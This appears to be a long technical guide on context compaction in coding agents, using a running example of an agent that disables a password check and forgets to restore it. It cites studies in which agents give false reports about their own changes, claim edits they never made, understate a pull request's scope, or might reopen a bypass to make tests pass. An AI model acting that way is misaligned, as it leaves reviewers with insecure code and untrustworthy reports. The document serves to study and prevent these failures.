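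Some harnesses give the model access to this record. Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery* that Cursor's agent receives a reference to the history file after each summary and can search the file. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) saves the history to a file when the context window is 99% full and puts the file's path in the summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a log that the harness can only add to. The log is separate from both the harness and the environment where the code runs, so it survives if either crashes. The model can request part of the log, such as the events just before an edit.

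Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues argue in *You don't need long context* (2026) that an agent with a searchable record doesn't need to keep everything in its context. They imagine an agent that tosses coins and must later give the result of a particular toss. Even if a summary has left out the result, the agent can look it up in the complete record.

In the coin example, the agent knows that it lacks the answer. Katz notes that searching the history helps only "if the agent knows that it needs more details". At step 200, however, the summary seems complete to the agent, and the open login looks like an ordinary finding.

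An experiment in *CliffCompaction* (2026) suggests that summaries make agents less likely to look things up. On real repair tasks, agents with their full history reread files 10.9 times per task. Summarisation added 2.35 rereads, while three methods that visibly dropped old tool outputs added between 3.8 and 5.04. The paper attributes this difference to agents accepting a plausible paraphrase instead of returning to the source. But some summaries may have contained what the agent needed, and the experiment covered files rather than transcripts. A sensible precaution is to require the agent to search the transcript for the affected file before any report, whether or not it thinks it needs to.

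The transcript can also be incomplete. EshAlora (2026), in *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?*, describes a long fiction chat in Anthropic's app. After earlier compactions, the app had sent the model a notice that a file contained the full conversation. After a compaction on 29 September 2026, the file went back only to that night. This is one user's account of a non-coding chat, but anyone who relies on a transcript can check that it begins with the first message. Jarmak's design keeps the original record unchanged and derives shorter notes from it, so a later process can rebuild the notes if they omit something.

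### Cloudflare's database

Cloudflare's system for finding vulnerabilities keeps its working state in a SQLite database. It began as about 450 lines of instructions that led an audit through seven phases in one session. As the context window filled up, the model lost track of bugs it had found earlier, and after a crash the audit had to start again. The engineers then gave each phase its own agent and connected all the agents to the same database.

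The database stores each record under its run, repository and audit stage. If the bug-hunting stage fails on the invoice service in run 12, for example, the system can look up what that stage had saved for that repository in that run and continue from there. A later run can reuse the same records. Agents save findings as they make them, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Cloudflare's engineers advise building this storage before running agents in parallel, so that one unforeseen error does not destroy five hours of work.

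Because the database holds the state, no agent has to remember the whole audit. Each has one narrow task and uses less than a quarter of its context window, so it should rarely need compaction. A temporary edit and its explanation can then stay in the context together until the task ends. If the next agent works in the same copy of the code, it could inherit the edit without the explanation. Cloudflare reduces this risk by testing reported flaws on untouched code.

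An external record can also be wrong. Cloudflare found that a model provider sometimes returns an error message as ordinary text with a success code. Unless the system checks the text, it logs an empty run as a completed one. If this happened to a task meant to restore the password check, the database would show the task as done even though the check had not been restored.

Cloudflare describes storing findings and the progress of each stage, but not temporary edits. A team with a similar system could add a table of open changes under the same three values. The harness could then warn the next agent about any open entry for its repository.

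### Do written records reduce errors?

Nobody appears to have measured whether markers, lists or transcripts reduce an agent's false reports about its own changes. The closest studies measure general performance, mostly by counting finished tasks.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test on search tasks. Clearing old tool outputs improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and clearing them while also keeping notes with the memory tool improved it by 39%. The notes therefore improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone, though the tasks did not involve coding.

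In coding tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the value of a summary depends on how far the work has progressed. When they interrupted runs a quarter of the way through, agents that continued from the existing files finished 66.7% of tasks without a summary and 64.0% with one. At the halfway point, a summary raised the rate from 58.1% to 72.7%.

Belcak and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the agent starts afresh after every action with only the task and a short written state. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. A model can evidently work well from a short written state, but the scores don't show whether that state included every temporary edit.

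In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Ledger, a system in which the harness itself records which parts of files the agent has read, which files it has changed and which commands it has tried. Ledger shows the model a short version of this record before each step. It also checks each proposed command against the record. For example, it blocks the agent from rereading an unchanged file if the first reading is still in the context. On 500 repair tasks, Ledger raised the success rate of GPT-5 mini from 56.2% to 64.2% and that of MiniMax M2.5 from 75.8% to 81.0%.

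With MiniMax M2.5, showing the record alone raised the number of solved tasks from 379 to 385, while checking commands alone raised it to 402. With GPT-5 mini, either part alone gave nearly the full gain. The MiniMax result suggests that a list of temporary changes may work better if the harness also checks it before accepting a report. However, Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The agent also kept its full history in these tests, so the gains do not show how well a record makes up for compaction. Ledger does not record why the agent made an edit. In the login example, it would record that the agent changed the login file, but not that the agent meant to change it back.

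## Choosing when to compact and checking what survived

In the login example, the harness compacted the history at step 120, while the password check was still bypassed. If the agent had finished its page tests and restored the check first, the summary could have safely left out the bypass. Better timing can therefore prevent some losses, and reviewing the summary can catch others, especially while the full history is still available.

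### Waiting, pausing or starting afresh

Most harnesses compact when the history reaches a limit. The model doesn't have to decide when to compact, and a high limit keeps the number of compactions low. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran OpenCode on long research and programming tasks with thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold, and twice or less at the highest.

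Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about 1 million tokens, each scored about the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, did worse with early compaction. Its score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, was 0.38 with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 and above. The samples were small, with three papers and two runs per setting.

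These scores measure finished work and don't show everything the summaries lost. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a program it can run but whose source code it can't see. The prompt contains three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

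Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6.2% of the users' feature requirements, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. A note to restore the password check resembles an instruction about how to work, because the agent can continue without it. But the note comes from the agent rather than the user, so its chance of surviving may differ.

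A natural break for compacting comes at the end of a stage of work, for example when the agent has found the cause of a bug but hasn't started the repair. It then needs its conclusions but not most of the searches that led to them. If the agent has made temporary changes, the best time to compact is just after it has undone them. A harness that keeps a list of these changes could prompt the agent to undo any that remain when the context window is 80% full, then compact at 90% whether or not it has. If the agent still needs a temporary change at that point, the summary has to include it.

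Starting a fresh session from a written brief takes more work. Jarmak recommends it when the agent keeps acting on a misunderstanding that the user has already corrected, such as proposing an interface the user has rejected. The new agent receives a specification with the settled requirements and open questions, a handoff describing the state of the code and tests, and an instruction with the next action. Whoever writes the handoff works from the diff and the raw test results rather than from the old agent's account.

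For the invoice job, the diff would show the altered password line, and the writer would have to decide whether to keep the change. Ordinary compaction doesn't require anyone to check the diff. But a restart also loses the record of discarded alternatives, so the new agent may repeat old searches. Jarmak supports the method with a simulation of more than 200,000 conversations, in which models performed 39% worse when instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. The simulation did not include coding agents.

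### Letting the model decide

Cline gives its model a tool for requesting a summary. Unlike a token counter, a model can recognise when a stage of the work has ended, but it may not use the tool. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-Coder-30B a similar tool and found that it rarely compacted before the limit, even with rules for doing so in its prompt. They then trained the model in two stages.

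In the first stage, the model worked on 379 software tasks while GPT-5.5-Codex acted as a judge. The judge saw only the history up to the current step and rewrote any output it considered poor. It made three kinds of correction:

- *Timing*: if the agent had already found the bug but was about to search again, the judge could replace the search with a compaction.
- *Summary*: if the summary left out the file to be repaired, the judge could add it.
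- *Continuation*: if the agent repeated a search whose result was in the summary, the judge could redirect it to the planned edit.

The environment ran the corrected output and the agent continued from there, so each run showed both how to write a good compaction and what to do after it. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to imitate 1,052 of these corrected runs, of which 53% taught it how to write summaries, 24% when to compact, and 23% how to continue.

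The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task eight times, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final code passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. The training method compares each reward with the average of the eight. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts score +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25, before scaling. Training then makes the outputs in the passing attempts more likely, including the decisions to compact and the summaries, which earn no separate reward.

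| Method | When it compacts | Token limit | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Never | 256,000 | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Fixed Compaction | At the limit | 16,000 | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL, also trained by reinforcement | At the limit | 16,000 | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| AutoCompact, first stage only | When the model chooses | 256,000 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, both stages | When the model chooses | 256,000 | 39.6% | 24.5% |

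AutoCompact beat both length-triggered methods, but its token limit was sixteen times as large, so the gap doesn't come from timing alone. In another test, where AutoCompact and the base model both had a limit of 16,000 tokens, AutoCompact solved more tasks at every spending cap from $0.10 to $4.00 per task, though the base model lacked AutoCompact's extra training.

To separate the effects of training and compaction, Zhang and colleagues ran the fully trained model but ignored its requests to compact. Carrying out the requests raised the success rate by 19.9 percentage points at a cap of $0.10 per task, but by only 1.9 points at $4.00. Compaction helped mainly by saving money, and most of the improvement at higher budgets came from the training.

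Reinforcement learning also improved the summaries. In a keyword search with spot checks, the share that lacked important information about the task or files fell from 3.1% to 0.2%, and the share without a concrete next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2%. A summary can include both and still give the wrong next step. On one Django task, the first-stage model mentioned an unresolved syntax error in its summary but then proposed finishing, and the run failed because of that error. A summary of the invoice job could similarly list the open bypass and then give "report the login flaw" as the next step.

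The reward depends only on the task's tests. If those tests never include a wrong password, a forgotten bypass does not lower the reward, so this training would not necessarily teach the model to record it.

### Measuring a summary by what the next agent can do

A success rate for a whole agent mixes the quality of its summaries with its skill at programming. CompAct-Bench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, separates them by changing only the model that writes the summary:

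1. An agent solves a task in three out of three runs without compaction. Chen and colleagues keep one of these runs, which took *T* actions.
2. They cut the run off partway through, after *b* actions.
3. The model under test shortens the history to about 10% of its length.
4. A fixed executor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the coding tasks, receives the original task, the shortened history and the files as they stood at the cut. It may take at most *T* − *b* further actions.
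5. The executor makes three attempts from the same summary, and the score is the average.

The action limit keeps the executor from making up for a poor summary by redoing the work. Twelve models wrote summaries for 200 tasks, and the executor finished 56.7% of them on average. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 68.5% and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro lowest with 46.0%. Results on the 96 coding tasks were better, ranging from 66.7% to 81.2%.

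The limit also makes the benchmark stricter than most real jobs. In the coding tasks, 92% of the failed attempts ran out of actions, and some would probably have succeeded with more time. The summaries were also limited to a few hundred tokens each, because the coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, depending on the cut. A harness that allows summaries of several thousand tokens has room for much more detail.

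One coding task shows what a missing detail can cost. SymPy, a mathematics library for Python, had a bug that made it lose a factor: given (*x* − 1)(*y* − 1), it returned only *x* − 1. Before factoring a polynomial *f*, SymPy removes repeated factors by dividing *f* by the greatest common divisor of *f* and its derivative. The faulty function took the derivative with respect to *x* only:

- ∂*f*/∂*x* = *y* − 1
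- gcd(*f*, *y* − 1) = *y* − 1
- *f* / (*y* − 1) = *x* − 1

The factor *y* − 1 appears only once, so SymPy should have kept it. The fix is to also include the derivative with respect to *y*, which is *x* − 1. The greatest common divisor of all three expressions is then 1, so SymPy leaves *f* unchanged. SymPy's existing helper function `dmp_diff_in` can differentiate with respect to any chosen variable.

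When the context was cut, the first agent had found the cause and read the helper but had not edited anything. The executor had eight actions left. With GLM 5.2's summary, which named the helper, the executor made the main edit on its second action and solved the task. Doubao's summary explained the bug correctly but left out the helper. With that summary, the executor spent its first five actions finding and reading the code again, and by the end it had changed only an import line.

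Eight of the twelve summaries named the helper, and four of those eight led to a solution. None of the four summaries that omitted the helper led to one. This is consistent with the omission causing those four failures, but a single task is weak evidence. If the four successes had fallen at random among the twelve summaries, all four would have been among the eight that named the helper about 14% of the time.

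The executor could at least find the helper again in SymPy's code, but the plan to restore the password check is not in any file unless the agent wrote it down.

How a summary words a fact can matter as much as whether it includes the fact. In a web-search task, the first agent had found an article that matched a rare clue, the number of people excluded from a clinical trial, but had eight authors instead of seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the mismatch. The three that treated the article as ruled out and the one that only noted the problem all led to the right answer. The other eight left open whether the article was the right one, and in five of those cases the executor used up all 39 actions.

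None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent remembers its own temporary edits. CompAct-Bench and the tests of AutoCompact score finished tasks, while Salle and colleagues come closer by checking whether summaries keep rules and instructions from the user.

### Checking the summary

Agents can often recover from a loss if something alerts them to it. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested this with tasks in which later steps depend on earlier results. Agents passed the first check on a step 77.2% of the time when compaction had removed a result they needed, compared with 84.5% when the result was still in the context. Further attempts reduced the gap to 1.9 percentage points, but the agents needed about twice as many extra checks. In the login example, no check fails, so nothing alerts the agent to the loss.

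After Gemini CLI writes a summary, it makes another model call, the "Probe" turn, in which the model looks for critical information that the summary has lost. None of the other 12 agents in Rombaut's study checked its summaries. The extra call costs money at every compaction, and it helps only if the model considers the bypass critical. Rombaut doesn't measure how many omissions the check catches. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which covers releases from July 2026, describes Gemini CLI's context management as graph-based distillation, so the check may have changed since Rombaut's study.

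A more targeted check compares the agent's own account with the files:

1. Just before compaction, the harness asks the agent to list every edit it still intends to undo. The agent can use its full history to answer.
2. The harness compacts the history.
3. It asks the same question again, and the agent now answers from the summary.
4. It compares both answers with the written list of changes and with a search for `TEMP-` in the code.

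If TEMP-07 appears only in the first answer, it was lost in the summary and the harness can put it back. If the search finds a marker that is in neither answer, the agent had probably overlooked the edit before compaction. To save compute, the harness can skip the second question and copy the first answer into the new context word for word, but it has to copy it again at every later compaction.

A diff against the baseline catches edits that have neither a marker nor an entry. The agent should read the diff before compaction, while it still has its full history to help it label each change "keep" or "undo". The labels are more useful in the summary than the diff would be, because a long diff would use up much of the space that compaction is meant to free.

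Whoever checks a summary should look for altered notes as well as missing ones. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) distinguishes four types of error. Suppose the agent's original note was "I disabled the password check for the page tests and must restore it afterwards." The errors could look like this:

| Error | What the summary might contain | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about the password check | The agent reports the open login as an existing flaw |
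| Weakening | "The login code may need another look" | The agent puts it off or investigates from scratch |
| Flipped negation | "The password check must not be restored" | The agent protects the bypass |
| Invented requirement | "The user wants logins without passwords" | The agent treats the bypass as a feature |

A search for the words "password check" would miss the flipped negation, because the phrase appears in both versions of the instruction. The harness has to compare the whole instruction or keep the original wording.

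*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests a summary by running the agent for a few steps from the point of compaction, once with the earlier context and once with the summary. It then compares how often the agent's actions fail or repeat earlier work. This could catch a missing file name quickly, but it would probably miss the bypass, since the agent in the login example doesn't run into the open login until 80 steps after compaction.

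Putting information back doesn't always help either. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a harness that, after each compaction, restored the last finding from the agent's exploration of the code. The reminder made no measurable difference to how many real repository tasks Gemma 4 31B solved. It had seemed likely to help because, in 16 earlier runs, 53 of 83 exact repeats of a read, command or question came after a compaction. A note about an open bypass has a different purpose, and its effect on false reports would need a separate test.

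### Testing whether compaction caused the error

A false report after compaction may have another cause, so Jarmak advises blaming the summary only if a different version of the same history could plausibly have changed the agent's decision. You can test this by repeating the task with and without the missing item.

Jarmak illustrates this with a summary that omits one fact: a service still needs an old interface when engineers roll back a release. The agent then recommends removing the interface. To test the explanation, an engineer adds a rule that summaries must keep such dependencies, rebuilds the summary from the saved transcript and runs the task several times with each version. The example is hypothetical, but the same test would work for the login:

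1. Restore the files, the database and the test server to their state at step 120.
2. Prepare two copies of the summary. Add one sentence to the second: "The agent disabled the password check at step 40 and must restore it."
3. Run the agent from each copy with the same model, settings, tools and action limit.
4. Count how often it reports the open login as an existing flaw.

If the extra sentence eliminates most of the false reports, its absence probably caused them. If they remain just as common, a better summary won't solve the problem. The sentence might also work only because it draws attention to the login file. A third copy with a neutral sentence, such as "The agent read the login file at step 38," would test that.

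The same agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so one run of each version is not enough to tell whether the note has an effect. Suppose an engineer has ten saved sessions with similar bypasses and runs each one with and without the note. Only the sessions where the two results differ count as evidence. If the note had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version. The chance that all of them would favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, if six sessions differ, and 50% if only two do.

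The engineer should also test a new summary rule on other tasks before adopting it, because extra material can distract the agent. Jarmak recommends keeping a rule only if it improves results without causing new failures elsewhere. The best evidence Jarmak cites for tuning summaries this way comes from office, app and question-answering tasks, so the benefit for coding agents is still an inference.

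### What the summary needs in the login example

If the agent has to compact while the login is open, the summary can leave the undo command and the test to the written entry for TEMP-07. The summary itself should contain:

- **The change and its author:** the agent disabled the password check in `password_ok` at step 40, to reach the pages behind the login.
- **The status:** the bypass is still open, and the details are under TEMP-07 in `../run-notes`.
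- **The end point:** the agent must restore the check when the page tests are finished, and before it reports anything about logins.

- **The next step:** finish the remaining page tests, which the summary should name, and then close TEMP-07.

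## Removing debug and bypass code before handover

The invoice agent may finish its page tests and hand over the code without closing TEMP-07. Agents seem to rarely leave debug code behind in short repair jobs. There is much less evidence about long jobs with compaction, so a check before handover is still worthwhile.

### How often leftovers survive

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, traced unneeded code back to the step that wrote it. They examined 7,660 successful runs of Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, with 18 different models. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on the longer tasks of DeepSWE. Their method has four steps:

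1. Replay the agent's edits and record which step last changed each line.
2. Split the final patch into blocks, which are runs of neighbouring changed lines that can be reverted on their own.
3. Have a language model label the step behind each block. Exploring the code, reproducing the bug and probing a hypothesis count as debugging. The other labels are fixing, refining and cleaning up.
4. Revert each block by itself and rerun the benchmark's tests. If they fail, the patch needs the block.

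The *necessity precision* (NP) of a patch is the share of its blocks that it needs:

NP = needed blocks / all blocks.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function, `parse_date`, that should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error instead. An invented agent submits a patch with four blocks:

| Block | Step that wrote it | Tests without the block | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check on the input's type | Probing | Pass | Unneeded |
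| A debug log line | Probing | Pass | Unneeded |
| The fix for empty strings | Fixing | Fail | Needed |
| A renamed variable | Refining | Pass | Unneeded |

The patch needs one block out of four, so NP = 1/4. Two of the three unneeded blocks come from debugging.

In the real patches on SWE-bench Verified, the tests still passed without 3,987 of about 15,200 code blocks, but only 154 of these (3.9%) came from debugging steps. Another 83% came from fixing steps and 11% from refining steps. The 154 blocks were in 55 patches, fewer than 1 in 100 of the patches.

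Agents do not often forget to remove their debug code, or far more of the unneeded blocks would come from debugging. Before the main study, Goel and colleagues registered a prediction that debugging steps would account for at least 40% of unneeded blocks. The figure across all file types was 25.7%, but nearly all of those blocks were regression tests that the agent had written before the fix. A project may well want to keep such tests, and the benchmark cannot evaluate them because it resets test files before grading. Goel and colleagues decided to analyse code separately after a pilot with two models, and the 3.9% figure for code depends on that decision.

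A long patch doesn't mean that the agent left debug code behind, either. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who originally fixed the bugs, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in agents' patches were needed, compared with 86.4% in developers' patches. These averages are high partly because more than half of the agents' patches have only one code block, which counts as needed by definition. Under a stricter standard that also compared the program's behaviour with the developer's version, agents scored 4.5 percentage points lower than developers. Unneeded code isn't necessarily harmless. When Goel and colleagues ran extra checks on 3,559 of the unneeded blocks, removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases.

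An older agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, left more behind. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) shortened 90 of 327 patches from its successful SWE-bench Verified runs without breaking the fix. About half of the removed lines were in scratch scripts that the agent had written to reproduce the bug. Goel and colleagues found that such scripts were almost never left behind in their newer runs. Better models may explain the difference, but so may Copilot CLI's own instructions and tools.

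### What the low count leaves open

The study covers only successful runs, so it excludes any run in which a bypass makes one of the benchmark's tests fail. It may also exclude runs in which the agent runs out of time before cleaning up.

The method can also attribute debug code to the fix. It assigns each block to the last step that changed any of its lines, so if the agent adds a debug line while probing and edits it during the fix, the line counts as fix code. If the agent bypasses a check on one line and makes a genuine repair on the next, the two lines form one block. The tests fail without that block, so the leftover bypass also counts as needed.

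In the study, a bypass that no test exercises would count as unneeded, because the tests pass with or without it. In an ordinary project, nobody reverts each block to check whether the tests need it, so the team sees only that the tests pass.

Most SWE-bench tasks are repairs to Python libraries that an agent can test without logging in to anything. The agent therefore has less reason to switch off a check than in the invoice job, so the 3.9% is probably a poor estimate for security testing.

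Goel and colleagues do not report whether any runs included compaction. Some may have, since GitHub says Copilot CLI starts compacting automatically when the context window is about 80% full. But most of the SWE-bench runs were probably too short to trigger it, like those Chen and colleagues collected. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in sequence, reports much longer contexts than common software tasks produce.

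Compaction is more likely in the DeepSWE runs, where agents wrote 3.7% of the unneeded code during debugging steps. Goel and colleagues had planned to test whether this share rises with the length of a run, but dropped the test because they found so few debug leftovers. Their result therefore mostly describes agents that could still see what they had changed. How often agents leave debug code behind after losing the record of their changes has not been measured.

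### Asking the agent or relying on tests

Goel and colleagues also tried two ways of removing unneeded code without the benchmark's hidden tests:

- *Self-audit:* a model receives the task and the final diff, and must justify every block or drop it. This was usually the model that wrote the patch, or a close relative. It had no tools and couldn't run anything.
- *Test-based pruning:* a program reverts one block at a time and leaves it out if the visible tests still pass. These are the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones.

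For this comparison they used the stricter standard, so code that behaved like the developer's version counted as needed even if no test required it. The self-audit found 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, and 65.7% of the blocks it dropped were in fact unneeded. Pruning found 67.3%, but only 46.3% of its removals were correct. For every 100 unneeded blocks, this works out as follows:

| Method | Unneeded blocks removed | Unneeded blocks left | Needed blocks removed by mistake | Patches that still solve the task |
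|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 36 | 64 | 19 | 98.2% |
| Test-based pruning | 67 | 33 | 78 | 89.1% |

The audit leaves most of the clutter but rarely breaks anything. Pruning removes most of the clutter, but also an even larger number of useful blocks. It removes code that no visible test depends on, and tests usually cover only part of what a program should do. Neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests exercised most of the useful blocks it removed.

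The 89.1% figure overstates how safe pruning is. Only 2,495 patches had suitable tests, and 1,468 of those had a single code block, which the method never removes. Every patch that pruning broke was therefore among the other 1,027, and roughly a quarter of those no longer solved the task. The audit covered 6,345 patches, so the two rows of the table describe different sets.

Pruning with the agent's own tests looked much safer in TRIM, where 327 of 330 fixes still worked. However, the hidden tests in that experiment checked only the reported bug, while Goel and colleagues also checked that existing features still worked.

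Pruning might keep the bypass in the login example, because the agent's page tests have no valid password and pass only while the login is open. When the program restores the password check, the tests fail, so it classifies the bypass as needed. Goel and colleagues saw the same mechanism in a simulation of pruning on nearly all the SWE-bench Verified patches, where the agents' tests prevented the removal of 617 of 2,717 unneeded blocks.

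A self-audit has a better chance of catching this bypass, because `return True` in a password check is hard to justify as part of testing invoices. The auditor also doesn't need to remember step 40, since the diff shows the changed line. But the audit could still miss it. Among blocks the tests didn't require, models dropped 40.5% of those that made the program behave differently from the developer's version in a way nobody had requested.

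Removing only the blocks that both methods select is safer than pruning alone. It left 98.3% of patches working but found only 27.1% of the unneeded code. For a handover, it makes more sense to have someone review every block that either method selects, because automatic deletion could remove a feature and a missed block could leave a login open.

An auditor should see the diff rather than only the history. Mathai and colleagues asked an agent running Gemini 3 Flash to shorten patches for the Linux kernel and let it run tests. When the agent received only the diff, 3.8% to 6.8% of its attempts were invalid, compared with 25.5% to 44.9% when it received only the history of the run. An attempt was invalid if, for instance, the bug returned or the patch grew longer. With only the diff, however, the agent shortened the patches by just 2.1% to 5.5%, while TRIM's search, which tested every removal,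 shortened them by 17.9% to 32.9%.

Goel and colleagues also wrote an instruction telling agents to revert each failed experiment before trying the next idea. They never tested it, because debugging had left so little code to remove. Adding it to a project's standing instructions takes little effort, but its benefit is unknown.

### Why "remove the debug code" is too vague

A general request to tidy up leaves the agent to decide which lines are temporary. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar decision on logging code, the statements that record what a program is doing. They took 387 changes in which developers had removed logging from real projects. For each change, they gave four coding agents with different models the source file and a description of the goal, but no list of the lines to remove.

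Nearly all the results were valid code, but only 11.1% to 19.6% removed exactly what the developer had removed and left unrelated code alone. Depending on the agent and model, 39% to 54% of the results missed at least one removal, and 50% to 65% removed logging that the developer had kept. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 made these extra removals most often.

The test is harsher than a normal clean-up, because an agent's choice can differ from the developer's without being wrong. Most of the logging was also permanent code that had outlived its use. Only 20 of the 735 removals from which Yuan and colleagues drew their tasks concerned temporary diagnostics. Still, the results suggest that instructions should specify which code to remove, as in "Remove every block marked `TEMP-`" rather than "remove the debug logging".

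### Who repairs the logging afterwards

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before accepting) from coding agents in 81 open-source projects. Humans made 72.5% of the later changes to logging statements in these pull requests, and bots made the rest.

This figure measures who makes later changes to log statements, not how much debug code agents forget. It counts every such change, including clearer wording or a different severity level, and excludes ordinary print statements, which are a common debugging tool. Later commits revised agents' logging less often than people's, in 77.2% of the pull requests that had introduced logging changes, compared with 81.6% for human authors.

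Only about 2% of the pull requests had a review comment about logging, so these repairs mostly appear as further commits. The changes people make after the handover will tell a team more than review comments will about how much debug code its agents leave behind.

One project in the study told agents to use debug statements freely but remove them before committing. None of the ten pull requests under this rule contained debug statements. Ouatiti and colleagues point out that the agents may never have added any, so this is weak evidence that the rule works.

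### Descriptions that do not match the code

A reviewer who relies on the agent's description may not look for a change that it leaves out. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They calculated a score from three signals:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

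The scope signal compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type signal checks, for example, whether a pull request that mentions tests changes a test file. The task signal checks whether the wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. Each signal adds at most its weight to the total score, and a total below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch.

By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, another coding agent. In a sample of 600 that two researchers labelled by hand, the score flagged only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of its flags were wrong. The true rate may therefore be higher than 1.7%.

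Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was that the agent claimed a change it had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the work, and 18.8% were placeholders or unfinished text. In the login example, the agent could make the first error by writing "removed all temporary test code" while the bypass is still there, or the second by describing the invoice repairs without mentioning that it changed the login.

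The score would probably miss both, because one altered line barely affects the length, file types or task type of a large pull request. Gong and colleagues suggest quick checks for reviewers, such as looking for an empty diff, an overly short description or template text, but these wouldn't reveal the bypass either. Someone has to compare the description with the actual changes.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. The mismatch may not have caused all of that difference, since an unfinished pull request is likely to have both a poor description and poor code. But the difference remained when Gong and colleagues accounted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent.

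### A handover procedure

The following procedure uses the baseline, markers and written list from earlier in the job to look for leftover debug and bypass code. Ordinary bugs in the finished code need a separate review. An agent can do most of the work, preferably in a fresh session with the task, the diff and the list of temporary changes. A person should decide what to do about anything that affects logins, permissions or other security checks.

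**1. Compare everything with the baseline.** These commands list new files, summarise the changed ones and show the changes:

```
git status --short
git diff --stat agent-baseline
git diff agent-baseline
```

The reviewer labels each block "keep", "undo" or "unsure" and gives a reason based on the task. "The tests pass" is not enough, because the tests may depend on a bypass.

A job that changes hundreds of thousands of lines produces too much to read this way. A rough search can pick out suspicious additions first:

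```
git diff agent-baseline | grep -nE '^\+.*(return True|verify=False|skip|console\.log)'
```

This would find the open login, along with many harmless lines. It would miss a check that the agent deleted without replacing, so the reviewer should also read the removed lines in files that handle security.

**2. Search for markers and open entries.** This command also searches files that Git ignores:

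```
grep -rn --exclude-dir=.git "TEMP-" .
```

The reviewer compares the results with the written list, which may also include changes outside the code, such as database edits. In Copilot CLI, the agent can also add "close TEMP-07" to its to-do list, because compaction keeps the to-do list's current state alongside the summary.

**3. The agent restores every disabled check and tests it.** For TEMP-07, it runs the undo command and the wrong-password check from the entry. The team should keep the wrong-password check as a permanent test to catch any later bypass.

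Some of the agent's page tests will probably fail now, because they relied on the open login. They need a test account with a known password. An agent told to make all tests pass might reopen the login, so the instruction should rule this out.

**4. Rerun the tests from a clean build.** After committing the result, the agent copies the project to a new folder:

```
git clone . ../invoices-clean
```

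The copy contains only committed files. The agent installs the project's packages there, creates a new database, and starts the service without any settings from the earlier run. If a test passes in the original folder but fails in the new one, it probably depends on something outside the commit, such as a scratch file, a local setting or a changed database record. The wrong-password test should run in the new folder too, because the earlier server may still be running old code.

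**5. The reviewer compares the description with the diff.** They find the change that supports each claim and the sentence that covers each changed file. Writing the description from the final diff helps, because the agent's summary may omit early edits or list changes it later undid.

If a temporary change has to stay, the description should name it at the top, with its location, effect and the condition for removing it. For the invoice service, the note could read: "Do not deploy: `password_ok` in `app/auth.py` accepts any password until the page tests are finished (TEMP-07)."

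## Reviewing the agent's finished code for bugs it introduced

A handover check can remove every temporary change and still leave bugs in code the agent meant to keep. The invoice agent might, for instance, close TEMP-07 and then rewrite the login function so that it accepts an empty password:

```python
def password_ok(user, password):
    if password and not matches_hash(password, user.password_hash):
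        return False
    return True
```

This version refuses a wrong password, so the permanent wrong-password test passes. But it skips the hash comparison when no password is given. No marker or list entry points to this code, so someone has to find the bug by reading the code or trying it out.

### Noticing a bug is harder than fixing it

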